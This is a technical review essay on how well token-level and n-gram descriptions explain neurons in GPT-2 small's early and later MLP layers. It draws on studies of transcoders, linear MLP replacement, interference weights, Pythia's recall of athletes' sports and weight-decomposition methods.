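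The sparsity penalty also favors giving individual tokens their own features. Suppose the model represents a token with three perpendicular features, each with an output vector of length 1 and an activation of 1. Reproducing them separately gives a penalty of 3. A single feature whose unit-length output vector points along their sum gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{3}$, so the penalty is only about 1.73. If the token is common enough, the dictionary will tend to learn a feature for it, even if no later layer treats the combination as a unit.

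Something like this may have happened in Goodfire's experiment. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that respond to the starting year in a fairly general way, but one cross-layer transcoder feature affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11, the year in the prompt used to select the feature. Goodfire remarks that some of the features look more like special-case lookups.

For the deeper layers this objection seems mostly right. McDougall and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small predicts text just as well without the raw embedding after layer 0, yet a dictionary for layer 8 still has to use features to represent that embedding. The same problem occurs in much larger models, where autoencoders also tend to produce features for particular tokens.

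The token-frequency explanation is less convincing for MLP0. GPT-2 learned from text with the same imbalance, so its own training could have led it to treat common words specially. Single-token neurons recur in retrained copies of GPT-2, which is evidence for this that doesn't depend on any dictionary. A transcoder also can't do well on MLP0 with single-token features unless MLP0's output depends mostly on the token. That argument needs a low reconstruction error for MLP0 specifically, which Dunefsky and colleagues don't report. Training a transcoder on a sample in which every token is equally common would also help test the explanation, because frequency could no longer favour some tokens.

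Another check is to remove features and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. One experiment did this with all 12 of Bloom's dictionaries on the text "Copyright (C", removing one feature at a time and recording the effect on features in the next dictionary. The strongest effects formed chains across several layers. One chain concerned being inside brackets, and another concerned words beginning with C.

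None of these chains started in the dictionary for the embeddings, though one ran through every later dictionary. The experimenter suspected that attention adds these features to the stream. Another possible reason is that about 12 features are active on each token at the input, so removing one probably leaves enough of the "C" for layer 0 to detect it. Removing all the features outside the chains ruined the model's predictions, so the features in the chains weren't sufficient by themselves.

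## How well tokens and n-grams predict activity at each depth

Dictionaries find mostly single-token features in the early layers, but their training favours such features. A simpler test is to predict each neuron's activity from a table of tokens. The best table gives each token $t$ the neuron's average activation $a$ on that token, and explains this share of the variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

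A bigram table uses the last two tokens instead of one, and so on. On the text used to build it, a table of longer sequences never does worse than a table of shorter ones, because it can give the same value to sequences that differ only in their earlier tokens. On new text it can do much worse, because most long sequences there are not in the table.

### Lookup tables in a six-layer model

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, tested such tables on every neuron of a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts that activate it most, built the tables from ten and tested them on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing if it reached half of its maximum activation. The token table stores the highest activation seen on each token, and the n-gram table does the same for each token together with the five before it.

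The N2G method adjusts how much context it uses for each neuron. It finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates the neuron, tests which tokens matter, and uses another language model to suggest replacements for those tokens. For example, it found a neuron in layer 1 that responds to "except" after words such as "everyone".

Suppose a neuron like this fires ten times in the test texts, nine times on "except" and once on "excluding". The token table has no entry for "excluding" and predicts a firing on all 20 occurrences of "except". Nine of those predictions are right, so its precision is 0.45. It predicts nine of the ten real firings, so its recall is 0.90, and its F1 is 0.60. An n-gram table might predict only one of the ten firings and make no false predictions. Its precision would be 1, its recall 0.10 and its F1 0.18.

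The actual averages for layer 0 are similar:

| Layer | Token table: precision | Token table: recall | Token table: F1 | N-gram table: F1 | N2G: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

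The token table predicts neuron activity less well in deeper layers, mainly because its precision falls. Even in layer 5, the table usually contains the token on which a neuron fires, but it can't be used to predict when the neuron will stay silent on that token. Most of the decline happens between layers 0 and 3.

N2G's lead over the token table is largest in layer 1, at 0.21, and falls to 0.10 in the last two layers. So a little context helps most just after layer 0, roughly where we would expect neurons that join tokens. However, even in layer 0, more than half of the token table's predictions that a neuron will fire are wrong.

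The n-gram table does badly for a different reason, which is that the same six tokens rarely appear in both sets of texts. Its precision is still high, at 0.97 in layer 0 and 0.86 in layer 5, so its low F1 doesn't show that neurons are insensitive to short sequences. Its recall doubles from 0.13 in layer 0 to 0.26 in layer 5, which Foote and colleagues attribute to later neurons depending on longer and more specific context. Repeated passages in the texts that activate later neurons could also raise recall.

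A neuron's depth is an imperfect guide to its complexity. Foote and colleagues found a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 with identical graphs. They also found a neuron that fires on almost any token in a repeated sequence, a behavior that no table of particular tokens could capture.

These scores may not apply to GPT-2 small. SoLU makes a neuron's output depend on the rest of its layer, and the tests used only texts with strong activations. A token table could do better or worse on the weaker activations that make up most of a GELU neuron's activity.

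### Explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) ran a similar test on GPT-2 XL using verbal explanations. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activates a neuron, based on texts where the neuron fired strongly. Another run of GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

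Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the scores were generally low and fell with depth. For layer 10 of 48, the average correlation was 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. A prediction with that correlation explains only about 2% of the variance, even after the best rescaling.

Bills and colleagues compared the explanations with a table of each neuron's average activation per token, and with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the top entries in that table. This baseline matters because an explanation such as "words about weather" could score well without describing any effect of context. The comparison also helped the team find neurons that depend on more than the current token, including some that respond to similes.

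The decline in scores is weaker evidence about tokens than the SoLU table is. A low score can mean that the neuron depends on context, that it responds to several unrelated things, or that GPT-4 described it badly. The second reason clearly matters in layer 10, where the average score rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched for easily explained combinations of neurons. High scores also need caution, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

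Scores fell sharply as the model under study grew, so GPT-2 small would probably score higher than GPT-2 XL.

### How much context GPT-2 small's vectors need

The most direct evidence for GPT-2 small concerns the residual stream. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a text with the one the model computes from only the last few tokens, and concluded that the last three are generally enough for a good approximation at every depth.

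Cosine similarity, the measure they used, can be misleading in GPT-2, so this result may be weaker evidence against a boundary than it seems. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the vectors of two random words have an average cosine of about 0.6 after layers 1 to 7, and almost 1 after layer 11. Even a vector computed from the wrong tokens would therefore look fairly similar to the real one. We would need to subtract this baseline to find out how much the last three tokens contribute.

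Ethayarajh did subtract it when comparing the same word in different sentences. The adjusted similarity fell with depth, and by GPT-2's last layer the vectors for the same word were almost as different as those of unrelated words. Common words such as "the" and "of" varied the most, even though they have few distinct meanings, probably because they appear in so many contexts.

The same study reports that a single fixed vector per word explains less than 5% of the variance after adjustment, and about 30% before it in most layers. The 30% is hard to reconcile with the cosines. If vectors of similar length have an average cosine of 0.6, one fixed direction must account for at least about 60% of their total squared length. The calculation may have removed each word's average vector first, as standard principal component analysis does. In that case it leaves out the part that a token table would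 store, and the low percentages are not strong evidence against such a table.

### Replacing an MLP with a linear map

Without GELU, an MLP just multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one layer's MLP at a time with the linear map that best reproduced its output on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh then measured the increase in perplexity on other text to see how much each layer depends on GELU.

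| Model | Layer 0 | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Not tested | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | +1.77% | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | +513.2% | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513.2% (layer 0) |

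Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 makes GPT-2 Medium about 1.6% to 2.5% worse. The paper's introduction calls replacing the first layer "catastrophic", but that result comes from Pythia-2.8B. GPT-2 Large is the only GPT-2 model with a figure for layer 0, and replacing that layer does little harm. The GPT-2 Medium experiments start at layer 1, and the paper has no results for GPT-2 small.

If replacing an MLP layer with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly, the map may be accurate or the model may hardly need the layer. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, also by Balogh, reports that completely removing MLP11 from GPT-2 small raises perplexity by only 16.9% overall. A 2% rise from replacing a middle layer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much perplexity would rise if that layer were removed.

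Layer 0 is different. Lad and colleagues found that deleting it was catastrophic in every size of GPT-2 they tested. If much of that damage comes from losing MLP0, then a linear map does nearly everything useful that MLP0 does in GPT-2 Large on ordinary text. This fits the extended-embedding claim quite well, since a linear map is enough to break the symmetry of the tied embedding.

It also suggests that MLP0 does little detokenization in GPT-2 Large, because a linear map can't make the effect of "_social" depend on whether "_security" follows. But MLP0 could still do some detokenization that matters for a small share of tokens. A 1.77% increase in perplexity is an increase of 0.018 in the average loss, and if all of it fell on a tenth of the tokens, their average loss would rise by 0.18.

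For GPT-2 small, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports only the average length of the linear fit's error. It is 10.9 for MLP0 and 8.2 for MLP1, then rises with every layer to 44.1 for MLP11. These figures aren't scaled by the length of the MLP's output, so they don't show which layers are the most nonlinear.

### Needing nonlinearity and depending on the token

Balogh also tried to predict where the linear map does harm. At each position, the harm is

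$$\delta = L_{\text{linear}} - L_{\text{full}}$$

where $L_{\text{linear}}$ is the loss on the next token with the linear map, and $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the real MLP. In GPT-2 Medium, 13 features, including the token's frequency, its part of speech and whether it is a piece of a word, explained 0.2% of the variance in $\delta$ at layer 1. They explained 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.8% at layer 23. Balogh concludes that a token's identity says almost nothing about whether it needs the nonlinearity.

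This is consistent with a token-dependent MLP0, because $\delta$ measures how much removing GELU hurts performance, not what the MLP's output contains. If MLP0's output were an exactly linear function of the token embedding, the token would determine the output completely, but $\delta$ would be zero everywhere and token features would have no variation to predict.

Pythia-2.8B shows the opposite case. Its MLP0 depends only on the current token by design, but it is also the layer that suffers most from a linear replacement. (Part of that damage may come from a poor fit. The MLP0 input has only one value per distinct token, and 10,000 tokens of text may contain only two or three thousand distinct tokens, about as many as the model's 2,560 dimensions.)

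The 0.2% figure is also for layer 1, not layer 0. $\delta$ depends on the actual next token, so we wouldn't expect the current token to predict $\delta$ well even if the current token determined the MLP's output.

Balogh's evidence that context matters more than the token is weak in the early layers. Balogh trained one classifier on the token embedding and another on the rest of the MLP's input to predict where the linear map could replace the MLP. At layer 1, their AUROC scores were 0.533 and 0.538, where chance is 0.5. The scores differ clearly only in the last layer, layer 23, where they were 0.567 and 0.605.

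The part Balogh calls context also includes the outputs of all earlier MLPs. At layer 1 that is MLP0's output, which contains the token's identity in another form if the extended-embedding claim is correct. The context-only classifier may therefore have had plenty of information about the token.

Balogh also listed the 221 tokens for which the linear map did the most harm on average at layer 12, then measured the harm for the same tokens in other texts. Its correlation with the original harm was 0.041 on other Wikipedia articles and −0.062 on fiction. These low correlations are better evidence against a fixed list of tokens that need nonlinearity, although some averages came from as few as ten occurrences and could be mostly noise. The test was on a middle layer, so it does not bear on the claim about MLP0.

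### From word forms to shared contexts

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examines which tokens have similar vectors before and after the first two layers of a model. The model has GPT-2 small's architecture and a tied embedding, but Shravan trained it from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text. For 48 words from six families, such as forms of "run" or words ending in "-tion", Shravan counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours were on a hand-made list of its relatives.

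| Vectors compared | Neighbours in the word's family |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | 28% |
| After layer 0 | 27% |
| After layer 1 | 16% |

The nearest neighbours of "nation" in the embedding include "Nation", "world" and "population". After layer 1, they include "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". Shravan interprets this as a shift from similarity of form to similarity of context.

Shravan's abstract attributes this change to the first layer, but almost all of it happens in the second, layer 1. MLP0 may still alter the embedding, because the vector after layer 0 includes the raw embedding, which could preserve the old neighbours even if MLP0's own output has quite different ones. The result suggests that the re-encoding of tokens continues in layer 1, as do the single-token neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium.

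Shravan trained a second model that computes each token's input vector from its spelling, using a learned linear map. Its family scores hardly changed, going from 22% to 24% and then 23%, and it predicted text better than the tied model. So losing word-form similarity early isn't necessary for good predictions. The second model also has a separate output matrix, so tying may partly explain why the first model reorganises its vectors, but the comparison can't separate the effect of untying from that of the spelling-based inputs.

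Both layer-by-layer results come from a single training run. Shravan warns that larger models with more training may behave differently. OpenAI's GPT-2 small also learned from different text.

### What is measured on GPT-2 small

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | Closest other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting neurons from token and n-gram tables | None found | Six-layer SoLU model |
| Scores of verbal explanations by layer | None found | GPT-2 XL |
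| Comparing full vectors with those from the last few tokens | Yes | Not needed |
| Comparing a word's vectors across sentences | Yes | Not needed |
| Error of a linear fit to each MLP | Yes, but not scaled by output size | Not needed |
| Loss after replacing an MLP with a linear map | None found | GPT-2 Medium from layer 1, all of GPT-2 Large |
| Word families among nearest neighbours | None found for OpenAI's weights | Same architecture, retrained |

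The first row is the most surprising gap, because building token tables for all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small would take little more than one pass over a large text. Testing the tables on new text would give the $R^2$ for every layer, and adding bigram tables would show where the previous token improves predictions most.

Evidence from related models suggests that the single-token description gets gradually worse from layer 1 onwards. Gibson found that some layer 0 neurons in GPT-2 small respond to the wider text, so that layer isn't a pure token table either. In the SoLU model, most of the decline in the token tables' accuracy happens by layer 3, but GPT-2 small has twice as many layers, so the same decline may be spread over more of them.

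## Why the description breaks down in deeper layers

A table of single tokens describes GPT-2's first MLP fairly well and its later layers poorly. Researchers have blamed the number of possible inputs, superposition, and the way each layer builds on earlier ones. A better method could describe the later layers if the only obstacle is that nobody can list the inputs or read the neurons one by one, but it would not help with any part of their computation that has no description simpler than the layers themselves.

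### Too many inputs to list

A table for MLP0 needs one row of 768 numbers per input. At four bytes per number, its size depends on how many tokens the output is allowed to depend on:

| Input | Possible inputs | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,257 | 154 megabytes |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 7.8 terabytes |
| Three tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 390,000 terabytes |

A modern GPU could compute the two-token table, but nobody could read its 2.5 billion rows. The three-token table would fill about 20,000 large hard disks. A billion tokens of text contain at most a billion different trigrams, less than 0.001% of the possible ones. But listing only the sequences that occur doesn't solve the problem, because new text keeps producing new ones, as the n-gram tables for the SoLU model showed.

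Up to the first GELU, the effects of token pairs can be described compactly. If a layer-0 head gives the previous token a fixed weight, then apart from the effects of position and LayerNorm, an MLP0 neuron's input is a constant plus one number for the current token and one for the previous token. Two lists of 50,257 numbers therefore cover all 2.5 billion pairs. Two lists are no longer enough in MLP1. A neuron there receives the summed outputs of 3,072 MLP0 neurons, each of which has already passed its own combination of the two tokens through GELU, so the effect of the pair is no longer the sum of the two tokens' separate effects.

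Layer 1 also has no fixed set of input vectors. The heads in layer 0 average over all earlier tokens, with weights that change continuously with the context, so "_security" after "_social" reaches layer 1 as a slightly different vector in every text. MLP0 has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how quickly the relevant context grows in Pythia 2.8B as part of *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how the model recalls facts. They compared the vector at the end of a text with the one the model computes from the last five tokens alone, after subtracting the average vector to avoid the inflated similarities that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2. The match was closest in the early layers and declined gradually until about layer 10, but it was imperfect even just after layer 0. Ten tokens usually weren't enough either. They worked best for ordinary words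 and word fragments and worst for punctuation, so the tokens that most need joining to their neighbours depend least on distant text.

These numbers are too large for lists, but other descriptions may still work. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties can distinguish over a million inputs, and a researcher only has to understand the twenty. This works if the model represents such properties and combines them in ways that can be read from its weights.

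### Large weights that do nothing useful

The obvious way to measure the connection between two features is to take the dot product of the vector one writes and the vector the other reads. For a token $i$ and a possible next token $j$, this gives $w_{ij} = e_i \cdot u_j$. Researchers call this product a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number.

Superposition makes virtual weights unreliable. Turner, Wu and Batson studied this in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model has 16.8 million virtual weights from input tokens to output tokens, but the two matrices that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each weight independently. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others, and some of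 those end up large without being useful.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", a word from the capitalised titles of scientific papers, by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Attention and the MLP also give their highest scores to wrong tokens, "ely" and "ATION" respectively. The model still predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score. Someone who looked only at the largest weight would conclude that the model had learned a connection between "IN" and "utions", but that weight only makes the model's predictions worse.

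Turner and colleagues used two measures to find such interference. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads to output token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

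where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the model's probability for $j$. When "IN" is the current token, the probability of "utions" is close to zero, so even a large weight has little effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and both really do follow "IN".

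A feature that fires on line breaks in computer code shows another way that direct inputs can mislead. Information that attention brings from code-like tokens such as "public" activates the feature, and negative direct weights stop it from firing on spaces. Its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text, which on their own would suggest that it tracks position, but attention delivers a position signal that almost exactly cancels the direct one.

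Most of the interference is easy to remove. To include the MLP, Turner and colleagues replaced it with a transcoder (plus a correction for the transcoder's error) and wrote the whole model as 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But from a sample of 7,765 weights, they estimated that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, while the original model has only 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if they described it in terms of, for example, languages or parts of speech.

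These proportions come from one very small model whose loss was still falling when training ended, so they may differ in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 also has LayerNorm, which makes each connection depend partly on everything else in the residual stream.

Interference already occurs on the direct path from the input to the output, as "IN" and "utions" show. It does less harm to the study of MLP0 because researchers can run a token's complete vector through every neuron and get the exact total, interference included. Once there are too many inputs to run, they have to rely on weights between pairs of features, which interference makes misleading. Superposition is therefore an obstacle to reading weights in isolation. Methods that also measure what the weights do on real text can still work, although helpfulness took a lot of computation even for a one-layer model.

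### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* is the most thorough attempt to understand several early MLP layers together. It examines how Pythia 2.8B completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Nanda and colleagues chose athletes because the individual tokens of a name are usually not enough to identify the sport. The model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", as it combines the pieces of a split word, and then recall which sport he plays.

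They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, so the full model scores 100% by construction. (A few of these may be lucky guesses.)

The second post in the Google DeepMind series describes how they then removed one part of the model after another:

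| Simplification, each added to those above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A fixed linear map reads the sport from the last token of the name | 98% |
| No text before the name, and no attention from layer 2 onwards | 94%, or 85% using only the layers up to 6 |
| No MLP1 | 90%, or 81% using only the layers up to 6 |

The linear map comes from the weights of a single attention head in layer 16, not from training a classifier. This head attends to the name and copies the sport to the end of the prompt.

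For names of two tokens, they could simplify the first two layers even further. What remained was

$$\text{sport} = P\big(F(u_{\text{first}} + v_{\text{last}})\big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are tables with one vector per token, $F$ is the stack of MLPs 2 to 6 and $P$ is the linear map. The vector for the last name is its embedding plus MLP0's output, which is exactly the effective embedding. This model identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

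The description of the early layers worked about as well as anyone could hope here. The researchers knew every input, had removed nearly all the attention, and needed only three possible answers. The number of inputs was no longer an obstacle. They still couldn't explain the remaining part, $F$, which consists of five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons.

### Two explanations that failed

The simplest hypothesis was that each important neuron detects a combination of names by itself, just as one neuron detects "social security", and directly adds what the model knows about that person. The third post in the Google DeepMind series reports several tests of this hypothesis.

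Cutting the connections between the five MLPs did considerable harm, especially for connections that start at MLP2, which suggests that the neurons don't work independently. This result isn't conclusive, because the later layers might only depend on MLP2 to transform the names in some fixed way.

The team also found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model gets right, such as his league, his college's state and his shirt number. A neuron that detects the name should matter for all nine. But when they removed each neuron in turn, the effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with the effect on another. Only the effects on the two facts that are years, 1984 and 1992, were moderately correlated.

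A more direct test measured where the combination of names takes place. For a neuron's average activity $E$, define

$$E(\text{both}) - E(\text{first only}) - E(\text{last only}) + E(\text{neither})$$

This is zero if the two names simply add up. For the "social security" neuron, the result is 0 before GELU and about 1.16 after it, so the neuron does all the combining itself. Among the Pythia neurons that directly affect the answer, the neuron's own GELU accounted for a median of only about 23% of the combining, and most of it had happened in earlier layers.

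The other idea was that the model works in two stages. A neuron that adds up its inputs can't respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because

$$(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan}) + (\text{Tim} + \text{Duncan}) = (\text{Michael} + \text{Duncan}) + (\text{Tim} + \text{Jordan})$$

The first few MLPs might therefore scramble each full name into a nearly random code, as a hash function does, so that later MLPs can look up the code without confusing similar names.

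Some of the evidence fits this idea, since the MLP outputs were mostly 60% to 70% of the way to losing this additive structure completely. But a linear classifier could read the sport increasingly well throughout the supposed scrambling layers, where it should have been at chance. The early MLPs also produced larger outputs for real athletes than for invented combinations of their names, while a pure scrambler would treat both alike. The team rejected the strict version of the idea and thought a looser version might be partly true, but found it very hard to test.

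One readable neuron was found in layer 5. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its output with an average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of what it does is amplify a baseball signal that is already there. It also fires on "External" in "External Links", so even this neuron doesn't have a single meaning.

### Why there may be no steps to find

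After six or seven person-months, the team stopped and asked whether they should have expected to succeed. In the fourth Google DeepMind post, they begin their argument by distinguishing memorising from generalising. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for is almost no help in predicting which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a pure memorisation task, no general property of the inputs helps to predict the answer.

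An understandable circuit usually has intermediate steps that represent such properties, like edges in an image recognition model. If no useful property exists, the intermediate values can only represent properties irrelevant to the task, or arbitrary mixtures of individual cases. For example, a neuron might respond with strength 3 to LeBron James and 1 to Aaron Judge, with no further explanation for those values. The only complete explanation would then be the list of names and answers.

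The argument is convincing for facts that are arbitrary, but its conclusion is narrower than it may seem. The scrambling idea would have been an understandable mechanism even though its codes mean nothing. The team accepts that this kind of structure could exist, such as many weak classifiers that vote, but says it knows no efficient way to search for it. Recalling an athlete's sport is also not pure memorisation, since the last name alone predicts the sport better than chance. And it's possible that 1,500 facts are too few to reveal how 50,000 neurons are organised when those neurons also store many other facts.

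Rebuilding words in the early layers is also largely memorisation, because no general rule predicts the meaning of "sapiens" from the pieces "_sap" and "iens". The claim that MLP0 acts as an extended embedding doesn't explain how its neurons arrive at their output. It replaces them with a list short enough to be useful. By that standard, *Fact Finding* did nearly as well, since its list has only 1,500 names, each with one of three sports.

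Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as producing a "multi-token embedding" for a name and studying how later layers use it. Nanda has since described the results as fairly negative and suggested that other approaches, such as transcoders, are more promising.

Later work on facts has mostly avoided the problem. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models recall facts by adding up the contributions of several independent mechanisms that all favour the correct answer. This makes it harder to find one place where a fact is stored. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build MLPs that store chosen facts instead of taking trained ones apart. Their work shows that an MLP can store facts in an understandable way, but training may well produce a different one.

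### The readable part of GPT-2 small's last MLP

If depth alone made neurons unreadable, the last MLP of GPT-2 small should be the worst case. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, names 27 of its 3,072 neurons and describes them as a small program:

| Neurons | What they do |
|---|---|
| 7 "consensus" neurons | Fire on most ordinary text, each for a different kind of regularity |
| 5 "core" neurons | Fire together on unusual tokens and favour common words such as "the" |
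| 10 "differentiators" | Make wrong candidates less likely |
| 5 "specialists" | Respond to the ends of clauses and paragraphs |

The number of active consensus neurons predicts whether MLP11 is useful. The MLP raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven fires, and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven do. But the program describes patterns of activity, not causes. One core neuron's activity is an almost perfect indicator that the model is handling an unusual token, yet setting that neuron to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

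The remaining neurons, about 3,040, are opaque, and they seem to account for most of MLP11's effect. Removing the 20 neurons other than the consensus group raised perplexity by 2.1%, while removing all of MLP11 in Balogh's other study raised it by 16.9%. The effects of separate removals don't add up exactly, but the gap is large.

Balogh searched the other layers for the same structure, found nothing comparable, and concluded that a readable program forms only at the end of the network. The evidence for this is weak. The search measured how often pairs of neurons fire on the same tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The core neurons of layer 11 reach 0.998, and no pair in an earlier layer exceeded 0.384. However, the automatic version of the search reached only 0.123 in layer 11, so it missed the neurons Balogh already knew about and could have missed similar groups in earlier layers. It would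 also have missed a different kind of program.

"Opaque" here means that Balogh could not interpret the neurons individually. Balogh mentions sparse autoencoders as a way to find more structure in the neurons but did not try any.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

A newer family of methods splits each of the model's weight matrices into pieces of the form $u v^\top$, where $v$ determines what the piece reads and $u$ what it writes. These methods train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. A piece can involve many neurons at once, so it doesn't matter whether single neurons make sense.

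*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied one version to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Some pieces of MLP0 were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and another only on "Woods". Suppressing the pieces for one sentence made its correct sport much less likely and hardly affected the other sentence. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

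Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP. A simpler reading is that the piece for "Woods" is part of that token's extended embedding, which already includes an association with golf. Either way, two sentences are too few to tell whether the method would produce a manageable number of pieces for thousands of names.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) split all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model into about 10,000 working pieces. The model has the same width as GPT-2 small and the same number of neurons per MLP, and it needs an average of 205 of these pieces at each position. The method didn't use more pieces when it was allowed more, whereas the number of transcoder features grew with the size of the dictionary. This makes it less likely that the pieces are a product of the method's settings.

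The account is still incomplete. With only the important pieces active, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to switch the supposedly unimportant pieces on and off. The model's predictions held up fairly well under a short search, but a longer one destroyed them.

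Cao, Pruinelli and Thai provide the best evidence on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). Their method, ASPD, ties each piece of a matrix to a feature in the model's activity. To test whether the pieces make sense, they gave a language model four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out. They scored one matrix in each of three models, and random guessing would give a score of 0.20. VPD is the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

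| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP in layer 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP in layer 13 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention in layer 17 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

ASPD's scores fall only slightly from the first layer of GPT-2 small to the middle layers of much larger models. VPD is hardly better than guessing in the middle layers, so a researcher who had tried only VPD might have concluded that those layers were unreadable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the models and matrix types also differ.

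Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small. In MLP7 they found a piece that reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and passes its output to another that writes a more general signal about news. They removed one pair of pieces from an attention head that Wang and colleagues had identified in the name-completion task, which suppressed most of the head's usual attention pattern. These are selected examples, and they are less detailed than one would like. One piece represents any token that follows a name, but the task requires a signal that the token follows "John" in particular. Several others are only partly understood.

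### A limit of the methods or of the model?

Results on transcoders leave open how far into GPT-2 small a description based on tokens holds. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that the number of features tied to particular tokens drops in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma models but not in GPT-2 small, and suggests rotary position encoding as the likely reason. If this is right, descriptions based on tokens could remain useful further into GPT-2 than results from newer models suggest. But transcoders learn features for tokens partly because tokens are frequent, so these features may exaggerate how much the deeper layers depend on tokens.

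*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single MLP neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, these copies account for over half of the activity in late layers. The other features vary more between training runs and correspond less well to anything in the MLP. So some late-layer neurons are more readable than is usually thought, and some of the extra structure that dictionaries seem to find may not be in the model.

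Neither the number of inputs nor superposition seems to be a fundamental limit. A description can give the properties that inputs share instead of listing them, and measurements on real text can separate useful weights from interference. Because layers build on one another, explaining one neuron or one layer at a time fails, but newer methods can follow a signal across layers. Memorisation is the only proposed cause that might stop every method, and only in the part of the network that memorises. Nobody knows how large that part is in GPT-2 small, but it might be largest in the early layers, which have to store thousands of split words and names.

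The five MLPs in *Fact Finding* are a good place to test this because their inputs and answers are known. One could apply a method like VPD, which doesn't seem to produce extra pieces when it has room for them, to 200 athletes, then 400, then 800, and count the pieces. If the number levels off, athletes share parts of the mechanism and there is something left to understand. If it doubles each time, the MLPs are close to being a list.
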